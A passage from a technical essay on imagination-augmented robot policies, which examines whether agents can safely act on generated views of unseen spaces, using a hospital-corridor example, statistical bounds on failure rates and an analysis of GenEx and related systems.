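# Imagination-augmented policies: agents that act on generated views of places they have not seen, and whether they can be trusted where errors are dangerous

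## What it means to act on predictions of unseen space

An imagination-augmented policy chooses an agent's actions using both sensor measurements and a generative model's predictions about places the sensors haven't reached. For example, a wheeled delivery robot in a hospital might approach a corner where two corridors meet. Its camera and laser scanner cover only the corridor it is in. It can slow to a crawl at every corner, which lengthens every trip, or it can keep its speed. A model trained on a large amount of indoor video generates an image of the next corridor as it would look from where the robot will be in three seconds. The image shows an empty floor, and the robot has to decide whether to stop or keep going.

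A picture like this is an imagined view. It may well be right, since most hospital corridors are empty most of the time. It may also be a hallucination, which is generated content that doesn't match the real place but can look just as plausible as a correct prediction. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a hallucination could lead to an accident. A robot approaches an obstacle it can't see, its internal state loses the obstacle's location, the model predicts a clear path, the planner selects that path, and the delay in execution leaves too little time to stop. The example is hypothetical, but it illustrates that the danger lies in the whole chain from prediction to motion, not in the picture alone. Before deploying such a robot where a mistake can injure someone or destroy the machine, people need to know which uses of its predictions the evidence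 supports.

### What the robot has to go on

The robot observes only part of its environment. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) describes this with a standard formalism, the partially observable Markov decision process. At time $t$ the environment is in a state $s_t$, which includes every wall, trolley and person. The robot takes an action $a_t$, and the state moves to $s_{t+1}$ with probability $P^*(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$. The robot receives only an observation $o_t$, drawn from $O(o_t\mid s_t)$, that leaves out most of the state. An unseen region is a part of the environment that no sensor reading has yet covered, because it is out of range or something blocks the line of sight.

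*Seeing Parts, Reasoning about Worlds* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses sets to define what an agent can conclude about such a region. Suppose a photograph shows a table with two mugs in plain view and a plant hiding part of the surface. The photograph supports "at least two mugs" but not "exactly two". Let $\Omega(S)$ be the set of complete worlds that fit a set of observations $S$. A claim is true if it holds in every world in the set, false if it holds in none, and otherwise undetermined. A new view $v$ can shrink the set but never enlarge it: $\Omega(S\cup\{v\})\subseteq\Omega(S)$. At the hospital corner, the set includes worlds with an empty corridor and worlds with a bed parked across it, so "the next corridor is clear" is undetermined and can't be called true until a measurement rules out the bed.

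It is hard to train a model to keep to what the evidence supports. The same team trained one to do this on 1.2 million questions about tabletop scenes. It gave the exact answer to 64.34% of 5,000 test questions, and to 50.43% of those from room structures absent from its training data.

A belief adds probabilities to a set of possible worlds. It is the agent's probability distribution over the possible true states, given everything observed so far, or $b(s_t)=P(s_t\mid o_{1:t})$. *3D-Belief* (Yin, Wen and colleagues, 2026) builds a generator around this idea. The system represents a three-dimensional scene in two parts, one observed and one imagined. When a new observation arrives, the system extends the observed part and replaces the imagined part with a newly generated one, because the old guess may conflict with the new evidence. It can also generate several different completions of the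 same hidden space.

That last ability matters because one imagined view is only one sample from a belief about the unseen space. Suppose the correct belief gives a 5% chance that a bed blocks the corridor. A generator that reproduced this belief perfectly would show an empty floor in 19 pictures out of 20, and a set of twenty independent pictures would show no bed at all about 36% of the time.

The generator in these examples is a world model, a term with no agreed definition. The Shanghai team propose defining it as a compressed model of how the physical world moves from state to state, built with finite computing resources. *Towards Safe World Models* defines it more practically as a learned model that builds an internal state from past observations and actions, and predicts what would follow from a candidate action. The practical definition fits better here because it covers both video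 generators and models that produce no images, and because it ties the prediction to a decision.

### The hidden present and the future

World models do two jobs that are easy to confuse, which *Visual Generation Unlocks Human-Like Reasoning through Multimodal World Models* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls world reconstruction and world simulation. Reconstruction uses several views of one state to generate a view of the same state from another camera position, $p_\theta(o_{\phi_{n+1}}\mid o_{\phi_1},\dots,o_{\phi_n})$, where each $\phi$ is a camera position. Simulation uses past observations and actions to generate what the agent will observe next.

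*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a photograph of a diver in mid-air. Viewers infer that there is a pool below the platform, although it is outside the frame. This is a guess about the present. Expecting a splash is a forecast that depends on that guess, because without water the same dive would end in catastrophe.

A video model asked for "three seconds forward, then left" generates one clip that both forecasts whether the nurse now in view will step aside and guesses what is already standing around the corner. The two predictions look alike on screen, but they need different corrections. The robot can revise its forecast by continuing to watch the nurse. To find out whether there is a bed around the corner, it needs a line of sight, which it can get from a ceiling camera, a mirror, or a slower and wider approach to the turn.

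### What more training data can't settle

Textbook accounts divide uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness that remains however much one learns, while epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the first with a coin flip and the second with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person might give even odds in both cases, but could resolve only the second by checking a dictionary.

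Some of the robot's uncertainty is epistemic. If its model has trained on offices and few hospitals, its estimate of how often beds block corridors will be poor, and more hospital video will improve it. The problem is worse in a collapsed building, because the scene is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the model's training data. But even if training went as well as possible and the model correctly estimated that three corridors in a hundred are blocked, it could not determine whether this corridor is one of them.

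Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, formalizes this leftover uncertainty. Suppose a fair coin flip sets a hidden bit $J$. All training examples come from place A, where the labels are coin flips unrelated to $J$, but the model must predict the label at place B, which equals $J$. However large the training set, the uncertainty about B stays at one bit, while a single observation at B removes it. Young therefore splits epistemic uncertainty into a part that more data of the same kind reduces and a part that only data from elsewhere can reduce. The example is extreme because none of the training data comes from B. If even a small share did, the uncertainty would shrink as data accumulated, though the amount needed would grow in inverse proportion to that share. The blind corner is close to this extreme, since no training video shows what is behind this wall this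 morning.

Sources differ on whether to call the remaining uncertainty about unseen space aleatoric or epistemic. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, gives the rule of thumb that more training samples reduce epistemic uncertainty, while measuring more features of each case reduces aleatoric uncertainty. A glimpse round the corner is a new feature of the case, so by this rule the remaining uncertainty is aleatoric, whereas Young calls it epistemic. "Ambiguity" is a plainer name, and both accounts suggest the same remedy, which is to measure something new about the case at hand. Retraining an agent on ten times as much video after a near miss at a corner may therefore not address the cause.

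### From game boards to hidden rooms

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* traces the idea of using a model to predict events before they happen to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry working models of the world in their minds, and to Richard Sutton's 1990 Dyna architecture, which joined learning, planning and acting in a single loop. The phrase "imagination-augmented" comes from *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), in which Weber, Racanière and colleagues at DeepMind fed predicted futures to a game-playing network.

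Their agent uses an environment model, trained beforehand on recorded play, to predict the next frame and the reward from the current frame and a candidate action. For each available action, the agent runs this model forward, usually for five steps, feeding each predicted frame back in as the next input. An encoder network processes each imagined sequence from last frame to first and condenses it into a list of numbers. The policy network combines these lists with the output of an ordinary network that takes only the real frame, and computes a probability for each action.

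The main test was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so many mistakes are permanent. The agent solved 85% of levels, while a standard network without imagination stayed under 60% and an enlarged one reached 70%. To check that the predictions were responsible for the improvement, Weber and colleagues replaced the environment model with one that only returned the current frame, and performance fell far below that of the full agent.

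They also tried a deliberately poor environment model, whose imagined frames lost some game pieces and duplicated others. The agent did about as well as before. A simpler variant, which had no encoder and picked actions by their predicted returns, failed badly with the same poor model. So a policy can learn to discount inaccurate imagined frames, at least in Sokoban.

It's less clear that this carries over to a robot in a hospital corridor. The Sokoban agent could see the entire board, so it only had to predict what would happen next, not what was out of view. It also learned which predictions to discount over hundreds of millions of frames of play, in which failing a puzzle did no harm. A hospital couldn't let a robot have enough collisions to learn the same way.

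A year later, *Learning and Querying Fast Generative Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Buesing, Weber and colleagues, 2018) introduced agents that predicted a latent state, a compact internal description of the situation, instead of pixels. This made imagination require much less computation, and the agents beat strong model-free ones on the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man.

Navigation research extended prediction to places the agent hasn't seen. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) describes Pathdreamer, a 2021 system that generates panoramic colour, depth and object-label images for indoor viewpoints the agent hasn't visited. Planning with those images closed much of the gap to planning with the true ones. *GenEx* (Lu, Shu and colleagues, 2024) lets an agent revise its beliefs using generated street views instead of physically exploring. Seven years earlier, agents had been predicting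 the results of moves on a visible board.

### What trust would require

Papers on prediction usually report accuracy, which is a poor guide to safety. If beds block one corridor in a hundred, a model that always predicts an empty floor is right 99% of the time but misses every bed. Accuracy also counts both kinds of error equally, even though predicting a bed that isn't there only delays the robot by a few seconds, while missing a real one may leave a patient with a broken hip.

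Trust in a safety-critical setting would require a bounded rate of dangerous errors, a warning before harm, and a safe alternative action. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (2022) combines all three. A predictor runs alongside the robot's policy and raises an alarm when it forecasts a failure, which lets a backup policy take over.

The bound has to apply specifically to dangerous errors. For a failure predictor, these are false negatives, the failures that raise no alarm. The 2022 paper accepts that reducing false negatives may mean more false alarms. False alarms need a limit too, because a predictor that raises an alarm at every corner misses no failures but makes the robot slow down at every corner again.

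A warning is useful only if it arrives while the robot can still act on it, which depends on speed and stopping distance. Comparing the imagined corridor with the real one after the turn is an excellent way to find errors, but it may find them too late to prevent a collision.

Engineers call the alternative action a fallback policy, meaning the cautious behaviour that takes over when the system rejects an action. A drone might hover, and the hospital robot brakes. Stopping is not always possible or safe, since a fixed-wing aircraft can't hover and a robot that halts inside a burning building may be lost. *Towards Safe World Models* notes that even a formally verified check on actions can fail when its assumptions about state or timing don't hold.

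### How many clean trials it takes

A bounded error rate needs evidence, and the arithmetic is harsher than intuition suggests. Suppose a robot fails with probability $p$ on each trial, independently. The chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving gives the largest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a perfect record:

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

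If a system has no failures in $n$ independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, calculates the bounds for 20 and 50 trials.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) |

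Two hundred runs without a failure would be an impressive result in a robotics paper, but they can't rule out a 1.5% failure rate with 95% confidence. At that rate, a robot that passes 200 blind corners a day would have three accidents a day. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, it would have one about every fifty days, and showing that the rate is that low with the same confidence takes about 30,000 trials without a failure.

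One failure doesn't end such a test, but it means running more episodes. *CORE-RL* (2026), which evaluates learned policies in simulation, sets a looser target, a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence. Meeting that target takes 45 episodes with no failures, 77 with one and 132 with three.

All of this depends heavily on the trials being independent. *Physical AI* warns that robot trials may be correlated through a shared setup, a shared operator or continuous running. Two hundred passes around one corner in one building provide far less evidence than passes around two hundred different corners. The survey also asks that claims about rare events report exposure, meaning how often the robot met the hazard. If something stood behind the corner in only 4 of the 200 runs, only those 4 test the dangerous error, and even with no failures among them, the failure rate in such cases could still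 be as high as 53%.

Simulation is the obvious way to reach 30,000. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023) derives upper bounds on the probability of failure from a finite number of simulated runs, for any policy, and works out how confidence in those bounds changes when the real world differs from the simulator. But to test a policy that acts on imagined views, the simulator has to be right about how often something stands behind the corner and what it looks like, which is what is in doubt.

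## How an imagined view enters a decision, and whether it is evidence

A car approaches a junction on a green light, and the taxi in front stops abruptly for no visible reason. Getting out to look would be dangerous, but the driver can picture the street from the taxi's position and guess that an ambulance is coming. Lu and colleagues use this scene to introduce GenEx, which generates the views along a path the car hasn't driven and passes them to a language model that chooses what to do. They call this an imagination-augmented policy. Its safety depends on what the language model can learn about the street from the generated views.

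### From one photograph to an action

GenEx starts with one photograph $i_0$ and a short text description $l_0$ of the scene. An image generator adapted from the text-to-image model FLUX.1 extends them into a panorama $x_0$ that covers every direction around the camera. Lu and colleagues treat the panorama as the six faces of a cube, each 90 degrees wide, so a photograph with a 90-degree field of view fills one face and the generator invents the other five.

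The next step is movement, where an action $a_t=(\alpha_t,d_t)$ consists of a turn and a distance. Turning needs no generation, because the software can rotate the panorama. For the distance, a video model generates 25 frames at a time of the surroundings as the camera moves forward. One frame covers 0.4 metres in the training videos, so one run reaches about ten metres. The last frame is the starting picture for the next run, so the second ten metres build on what the model generated for the first ten.

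Either a person or GPT-4o can choose the path. Lu and colleagues use GPT-4o partly to protect image quality, because a path that runs too close to a wall degrades the frames that follow. This biases the choice toward routes the generator can draw well, which may not be the routes most likely to reveal a hazard.

The video model learned from more than 40,000 scenes in virtual cities, and Lu and colleagues used only straight 20-metre paths on which the camera hit nothing. The model had no examples of forward movement ending at an obstacle, so its imagined views may show clear paths more often than they occur on real streets.

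The policy has two steps:

$$X\sim G(\,\cdot\mid i_0,l_0,c),\qquad A^{*}=\arg\max_{A}\;\pi_\theta(A\mid i_0,X,g).$$

GenEx ($G$) first generates a sequence of imagined views $X$ under an instruction $c$, such as "navigate to the unseen parts of the environment". The language model $\pi_\theta$ then scores each available action $A$ given the photograph, the imagined views and a goal $g$, such as deciding whether to stop or go. The agent takes the action with the highest score. An ordinary policy scores actions in the same way, but without $X$. If other road users matter, GenEx generates a path to each one's position, and the language model receives all the results.

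The symbol $\sim$ means that the first step draws one sample. The second step treats that sample and the photograph as the same kind of input. The published prompt template introduces its pictures as "the views provided to me from my surroundings" and has no wording to indicate that a picture might be wrong.

Generation was also slow. Lu and colleagues report 0.031 minutes per frame, or about 1.9 seconds, so looking four metres ahead takes about 19 seconds. The ambulance would arrive before the agent finished generating the view, though faster generators can fix that.

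### What the test measured

Lu and colleagues tested the policy on more than 200 scenarios in simulated streets. Each included a text description, a question and four possible actions, and the correct action was the one a fully informed person would take. In the single-agent scenarios, the agent had to work out what was in a place it couldn't see. In the multi-agent scenarios, it also had to work out what other drivers or pedestrians could see.

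| Percentage of correct decisions | Single-agent | Multi-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 25.00 | 25.00 |
| GPT-4o, text only | 27.71 | 25.88 |
| GPT-4o, text and image | 46.10 | 21.88 |
| GPT-4o with GenEx | 85.22 | 94.87 |
| People, text only | 44.82 | 21.21 |
| People, text and image | 91.50 | 55.24 |
| People with GenEx | 94.00 | 77.41 |

GPT-4o's gains with GenEx are very large, but it still did worse than people without GenEx. People who had only the text and the image chose correctly 91.50% of the time in the single-agent scenarios, so most of the answers could be found without a generated view. GPT-4o's score of 46.10% without GenEx therefore mainly reflects a failure to use what was in the image.

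The control scenarios support the same conclusion. Lu and colleagues gave each scenario a counterpart, so if an ambulance drives toward the agent in one version, it drives away in the other. If the photograph and text were identical in both versions, GenEx would generate from the same distribution of pictures, and the language model would choose each action as often in one version as in the other. If the two versions also called for different actions, the agent couldn't average more than 50% across the pair. Luck aside, scores of 85.22% and 94.87% mean that such pairs make up at most about 30% of the single-agent test and 10% of the multi-agent test. In the other pairs, either the same action was right in both versions or the photograph or text contained a clue before GenEx generated anything. One scenario, for example, mentions what sounds like an emergency vehicle's alarm.

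The human participants answered each question three times, first from the text, then with the image, then with the GenEx video, so part of their final improvement may come from seeing the problem a third time. Lu and colleagues removed language-model answers that broke the required format, so the percentages describe only the answers that remained. In the multi-agent scenarios, a second copy of GPT-4o judged the reasoning behind each answer and accepted it in 72.11% of cases. In at least 22% of answers, therefore, the action was right but the judge rejected the reasoning.

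For safety, the most important number is how often GenEx generated a clear street where there was a hazard. Lu and colleagues don't report this, or what the agent did in those cases. Their accuracy score counts a needless stop and a collision as one error each. They didn't test the policy with deliberately wrong views, as Weber and colleagues had done in Sokoban, or with true views of the hidden places. These tests would have shown how much of the benefit depends on the pictures being right. Lu and colleagues list real sensors, changing conditions and the move from simulation to reality as open problems.

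### A path that returns to its start

Lu and colleagues did check the pictures for consistency. They had GenEx generate a walk around a closed loop and compared the last generated picture with the real one at the start. An image-recognition network, Inception-v4, converts each picture into a list of numbers, and the score is the mean squared difference between the two lists:

$$\text{loop error}=\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert E(x_{\text{start}})-E(\hat{x}_{\text{end}})\big\rVert^2 .$$

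Lu and colleagues averaged the error over 1,000 random loops, leaving out paths that obstacles blocked. It stayed below 0.1 even for loops of 20 metres. This is useful because a generated view that shows a different street at the end of a loop conflicts with what the camera recorded at the start.

A low loop error doesn't show that the pictures along the way were accurate. The only real picture in the calculation is the starting one, which the generator was given. If there is an ambulance behind a hedge and GenEx generates an empty road there, then a consistent route back to the start, the error is just as low as if it had generated the ambulance. A generator that returned the starting picture unchanged at every step would have an error of zero.

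GenEx also scores well on image metrics that compare generated frames with the true ones. But these metrics average over whole panoramas along clear paths, where most of what the frames show was visible from the start. At the resolution Lu and colleagues used, a pedestrian ten metres away covers about 250 of a panorama's roughly 590,000 pixels, so leaving the pedestrian out would barely change a score averaged over pixels.

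Yin and colleagues tested their 3D-Belief system for consistency and accuracy. When it generated views along a long path through a room and back, the last view matched the first with a similarity of 0.978, where 1 is a perfect match. When it had to predict the contents of a room from a single view, it scored 0.536 out of 1 on a measure that falls when it invents objects or misses real ones. The two scores aren't directly comparable, but only the second test is relevant to hidden hazards.

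### Why a generated view isn't a reading

A camera picture is evidence because the scene in front of the camera helped cause it. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) sets out the standard way to use such evidence. An observation model gives the probability $O(o\mid s',a)$ of observing $o$ after the agent takes action $a$ and arrives in state $s'$. The agent multiplies its probability for each state by this number, then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

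$$b'(s')\;\propto\;O(o\mid s',a)\sum_{s}T(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s),$$

where $T(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$. A photograph of an empty floor is much more probable if the corridor is empty than if a bed blocks it, so the photograph shifts the belief toward "empty".

The software that interprets real pictures makes mistakes. *Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations* (2026) handles this by passing each image through a classifier and using the classifier's probabilities in the belief update, with an allowance for the classifier's uncertainty. With a perfect classifier, the method reduces to the standard update. An imperfect classifier weakens the link between the bed and the belief but doesn't remove it.

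GenEx uses a different equation. Lu and colleagues freeze time, let the agent take imagined actions $\hat a^i$, and replace physical exploration with the probabilities of the generated views $\hat o^i$:

$$\hat b^{t}(s^t)=\prod_{i}p_\theta(\hat o^{\,i+1}\mid \hat o^{\,i},\hat a^{i})\;b^t(s^t).$$

The state $s^t$ doesn't appear in the product. The same number therefore multiplies the probability of every state, whether or not the corridor contains a bed. Call that number $K$. Rescaling the belief so that it adds up to one gives

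$$\frac{K\,b^t(s)}{\sum_{s'}K\,b^t(s')}=b^t(s),$$

which is the belief the agent started with. Read literally, the equation leaves the belief unchanged.

Lu and colleagues, however, expect a proper imagination to produce the same belief as physical exploration, and the extended version of their paper describes imagined observations as "just as informed" as physical ones. In practice, a language model in their system takes the pictures and outputs a percentage for each action, without calculating the equation. Nothing stops it from treating an imagined empty street as an observation of a real one.

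The objection applies to any generator that works only from what the agent has already observed. Let $S$ be the true state of the hidden place, $O$ everything the sensors have recorded, and $V$ a view generated from $O$ with some random noise. The noise has no connection to what is behind the wall, so

$$P(S\mid O,V)=P(S\mid O).$$

Once the agent has made full use of $O$, the generated view adds no information about this particular place. This is true however sharp the picture is, and a larger training set can only improve the estimate of $P(S\mid O)$.

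### One blind corner, with numbers

Suppose the hospital robot from the opening example reaches a corner where there is a 5% chance that a bed blocks the way. The penalty for a collision is 1,000 units, and the penalty for stopping is 10, whether or not a bed is there. Going ahead has an expected penalty of $0.05\times1{,}000=50$, so the robot should stop. It should go ahead only if the chance of a bed is below 1%.

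The robot now generates a view of the next corridor, and the view shows an empty floor. Its software treats this as a reading from a camera that detects 90% of beds and raises a false alarm in 5% of empty corridors. Such a camera would miss a bed 10% of the time and correctly report an empty corridor 95% of the time, so the software calculates

$$P(\text{bed}\mid\text{"clear"})=\frac{0.05\times0.10}{0.05\times0.10+0.95\times0.95}\approx0.0055.$$

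The estimated chance of a bed drops to about 0.55%, and the expected loss from going drops to about 5.5. That is less than 10, so the robot goes. The real chance of a bed is still 5%, because the robot has learned nothing about the corridor. The software generated the picture from a belief that already included the 5%, then counted the 5% again as evidence that the floor is clear.

Generating more views makes the error worse. If the software treats each view as an independent reading, a second view showing an empty floor lowers the estimate to about 0.06%, and a third lowers it to about 0.006%.

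The effect over many corners depends on how often the generator shows a bed. We assume the generator is perfect, meaning that it shows one exactly 5% of the time.

| What the robot does at each corner | Average cost | Collisions per 1,000 corners |
|---|---|---|
| Always stops | 10.0 | 0 |
| Always goes | 50.0 | 50 |
| Takes a real camera reading, then decides | 5.9 | 5 |
| Treats an imagined view as a camera reading | 48.0 | 47.5 |

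With the imagined view, the robot stops at the one corner in twenty where the generator happens to produce a bed. But those corners are no more likely than others to have a real bed, so the robot does barely better than one that never stops. A real camera with the same assumed error rates would reduce the average loss by about 4 units compared with always stopping.

### What generation can add

The objection assumes that the agent has already made full use of its observations. Language models often haven't, as GPT-4o's results on the street scenes suggest. A video model trained on millions of frames may have learned how rooms and streets usually continue, and the language model that makes the decision may be able to use that knowledge only through generated views. Similarly, working through a long multiplication on paper helps people get the answer, even though it adds no information about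 the two numbers.

Good evidence supports this defence. *MindJourney* (2025) gave vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, a world model that could generate views from other positions in the scene. Their spatial reasoning improved on both synthetic and real images, and with two different world models. *Imaginative Perception Tokens Enhance Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (Bigverdi et al., 2026) trained the model itself to represent unseen viewpoints as intermediate steps before answering. Neither method adds a sensor, so the improvement must come from better use of what the models already had.

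But the defence justifies a smaller change in belief than the imagined view seems to. Suppose a porter has worked in the hospital for years but hasn't been round this corner today. If the robot estimates a 20% chance of a bed and the porter says it's more like 5%, the robot has good reason to move toward 5%, but asking him repeatedly gives it no reason to go on to 0.55%. The generator is in the same position as the porter, and at a 5% chance of a bed the robot should still stop.

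*Representing the Unseen* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of what generated views contribute. It tested the language model GPT-6.1-sol on multiple-choice questions about scanned indoor scenes, with either the true view from an unseen position, a generated view from roughly that position, or neither. In one set of 622 questions, the model had a single photograph and had to imagine walking somewhere else. In another set of 300, it had two or three photographs that together covered much of the scene.

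| Percentage of correct answers | One photograph | Two or three photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 57.2 | 68.0 |
| With the true extra view | 66.1 | 75.7 |
| With a generated extra view | 54.7 | 76.0 |

With several photographs, a generated view was as useful as the true one. The generator could mostly redraw what the camera had recorded, and the new angle made it easier to compare. With one photograph, the generator had to invent much more, and the benefit disappeared. The true view added 8.9 points, so the unseen position did offer useful information that the generated view lacked.

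The drop from 57.2% to 54.7% is only about 16 questions, too few to support a strong conclusion. The 11.4-point gap between the true and generated views is more convincing, though it partly reflects misplaced views rather than hallucination, because the generated views were typically 1.4 metres and 14 degrees away from the intended position. Results were mixed on the questions closest to a robot's needs, and the samples were small. With a generated view, accuracy on the direction of open space fell from 60.4% to 52.7% (91 questions), while accuracy on the direction of the nearest obstacle rose from 38.2% to 45.5% (55 questions).

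Zhao and colleagues also found that true views could mislead the model. When the task was to identify the farthest object, adding the true view to the single photograph reduced the model's accuracy from 68.4% to 58.2%. A robot can therefore make a wrong decision even when its imagined view is accurate.

They then built a method that keeps the model's answer if it is the same with and without the generated view, and otherwise chooses which evidence to use. With one photograph, it reached 61.4%, 4.2 points higher than without imagination. So a generated view can help even when much of it is invented, provided the system doesn't simply accept it. In *When and How Much to Imagine* (2026), where the model can choose whether to generate views at all, results stopped improving after two imagined views per question and eventually got worse.

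*FlowBench* (2026) tested whether a model could work out the result of a described movement by first generating a picture of the outcome. The model was right 50.7% of the time this way and 55.7% when it answered directly. The paper attributes the loss to poor generated pictures, since seeing the true outcome did help strong models. This is a fair reading, and a good enough generator could in principle match the true outcome of a movement in plain view. For a place hidden behind a wall, however, even the best generator can only match the probabilities of what might be there.

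### Averaging losses instead of believing a picture

The correct way to use a generator is to treat its pictures as samples from a belief. The agent generates many possible versions $s_1,\dots,s_N$ of the hidden place, works out what each action would cost in every one, and takes the action with the lowest average:

$$a^*=\arg\min_a\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(a,s_i),$$

where $\ell(a,s_i)$ is the loss from action $a$ if version $s_i$ is true. With a large number of samples at the hospital corner, about 5% show a bed, the average loss from going is about 50, and the robot stops. The generated pictures have changed nothing about the corridor, but they have let the robot take the bed into account.

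A robot that draws too few samples can miss a rare hazard. If a hazard has a probability of 1%, ten samples will all miss it about 90% of the time, since $0.99^{10}\approx0.904$. Suppose the hazard is a collision that could kill someone, and the designers set its loss at 10,000. The expected loss from going is then 100, ten times the loss from stopping, yet a robot that averages over ten samples would usually find no danger and go.

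If a hazard appears in 1% of samples, it takes 299 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At the speed Lu and colleagues report, generating that many four-metre views one after another would take more than an hour and a half. A faster method is to make the generator produce the hazard more often, then reweight the samples to correct for this. For example, if half the samples contain a bed but the estimated chance of a bed is 5%, each sample with a bed gets a tenth of its normal weight and each sample without one gets 1.9 times its normal weight. The 5% estimate has to come from somewhere else, such as the hospital's records.

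Yin and colleagues come close to this use of samples. Their robot uses several generated versions of a home to decide where to search for an object. Its update also avoids double counting:

$$z^{t+1}\sim p(z^{t+1}\mid o^{t+1},z_o^{t}).$$

Here $z^{t+1}$ is the new scene, $o^{t+1}$ is the new observation and $z_o^t$ is the observed part of the old scene. Only the observed part carries over, so an earlier guess can't become evidence for the next one. GenEx lacks this protection because each run starts from the last generated frame.

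In simulated homes, the 3D-Belief robot found its target in 59.17% of trials. The language model Gemini 3.0, acting as the agent on its own, succeeded in 45.00%, and a method that mapped only observed space and explored its edges succeeded in 27.50%. On a real robot in a mock apartment, 3D-Belief succeeded in 55.56% of trials and Gemini in 23.08%. These percentages could come from as few as 5 successes in 9 trials and 3 in 13, so the real-world result is encouraging but may rest on very few runs.

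If a robot searching for a mug guesses wrong, it goes to the wrong room and can use its camera to correct the mistake. Yin and colleagues can therefore have the robot follow the imagined path that appears to make the most progress toward the target. The same rule would be dangerous at a blind corner. If there were a 95% chance that a bed blocked the corridor, ten sampled views would still include at least one empty corridor about 40% of the time, and a robot that followed the most promising sample would drive into the bed.

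The agent also needs to know how much real experience its estimate rests on. *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026) keeps a record of the evidence behind each imagined step, so that "nobody knows" doesn't look the same as "this is known to be rare". If $S$ is the total evidence and $W$ is the weight given to the starting assumption, the remaining uncertainty is

$$u=\frac{W}{W+S}.$$

It equals one before any evidence arrives and falls as evidence accumulates.

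For example, suppose $W=2$, split evenly between "bed" and "no bed". After 20 real passes with one bed, the estimated chance of a bed is $(1+1)/22\approx9.1\%$, and $u$ is also about 9.1%. If the robot then adds 180 imagined passes from a generator that always shows an empty floor, and counts them as real, the estimate falls to $2/202\approx0.99\%$, just under the robot's 1% threshold for going. The uncertainty $u$ also falls to about 1%, as it would after 200 real passes, although the robot has made only 20.

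Averaging even unlimited samples only reproduces the generator's own probabilities, which may be wrong. If the generator shows beds blocking 1% of corridors and they really block 5%, the average will understate the chance of a blocked corridor by a factor of five. Testing a model's calibration means checking whether its stated probabilities match real frequencies.

Imagined observations can also legitimately help an agent decide whether a real look is worthwhile. Planning methods such as POMCP, which searches through simulated futures, do this by simulating what the agent would do after each possible observation. With the camera from the example, the robot would get a "clear" reading about 91% of the time, and its estimate would fall to 0.55%. It would get an alarm about 9% of the time, and its estimate would rise to about 49%. The average of these estimates, weighted by how often each occurs,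 is exactly 5%, so imagining the look gives the robot no reason to change its current estimate. But the look would cut the average loss from 10 to about 5.9, so slowing down for a real glimpse of the corridor is worth up to about 4 units.

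## What agents do when the imagined view is wrong

A wrong generated view does harm only if the agent acts on it, so the outcome depends on the agent as well as the generator. Several recent experiments help separate their effects.

### Small errors over many steps

Many world models predict a short step at a time and use each prediction as the input for the next. Suppose that one step from a correct starting point is off by at most $e$. Suppose also that two starting points a distance $d$ apart lead to predictions at most $Ld$ apart. If $\delta_k$ is the gap between prediction and reality after $k$ steps, then

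$$\delta_{k+1}\le L\,\delta_k+e.$$

The term $L\,\delta_k$ is the old error, stretched or shrunk by the new step, and $e$ is the error that the new step adds. Starting from a correct measurement, $\delta_0=0$, and after $H$ steps

$$\delta_H\le e\,(1+L+\dots+L^{H-1})=e\,\frac{L^H-1}{L-1}.$$

If a model misplaces the robot by at most one centimetre per step, then $e=0.01$ metres. When $L=1$, the errors add up. When $L$ is above 1, small differences grow, as when a few millimetres decide whether a wheel clears a door frame or catches it. When $L$ is below 1, differences shrink, as when a controller keeps steering the robot back to the middle of a corridor.

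| Steps ahead | $L=0.8$ | $L=1$ | $L=1.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.4 cm | 5 cm | 7.4 cm |
| 10 | 4.5 cm | 10 cm | 26 cm |
| 20 | 4.9 cm | 20 cm | 187 cm |

With $L=1.2$, the same one-centimetre error can grow to almost 1.9 metres after 20 steps. This is a worst case, and real errors often partly cancel, but this kind of growth explains why a model can do very well in one-step tests and still be useless for planning. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* warns that small modelling errors can build up and break control when an agent repeatedly acts on generated futures.

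The usual remedy is to replan. The robot carries out the first few steps of its plan, takes a new measurement and predicts again from there. If it does this every five steps, it never acts on a prediction more than five steps old, and the bound at five steps is 7.4 centimetres.

Replanning can correct errors in things the sensors measure, such as the robot's own position. It can't correct the omission of the bed until part of the bed comes into view, because until then each new prediction lacks the same information. The bound doesn't help either, since leaving out a bed is a large error from the first step.

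### Objects that vanish or appear

In *Thinking with Imagination*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how often an image generator leaves out objects or makes them up. They trained a generator called Bagel on 544,000 examples of camera movements through real and simulated scenes. They compared 1,000 generated views with the true views from the same positions, using software to match objects by type and location.

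About 53% of the objects in the generated views matched a real one, up from about 36% before the extra training, and about 56% of the real objects appeared in the views, up from about 40%. The test is strict, because a chair drawn too far to the left counts as both a missing chair and an invented one.

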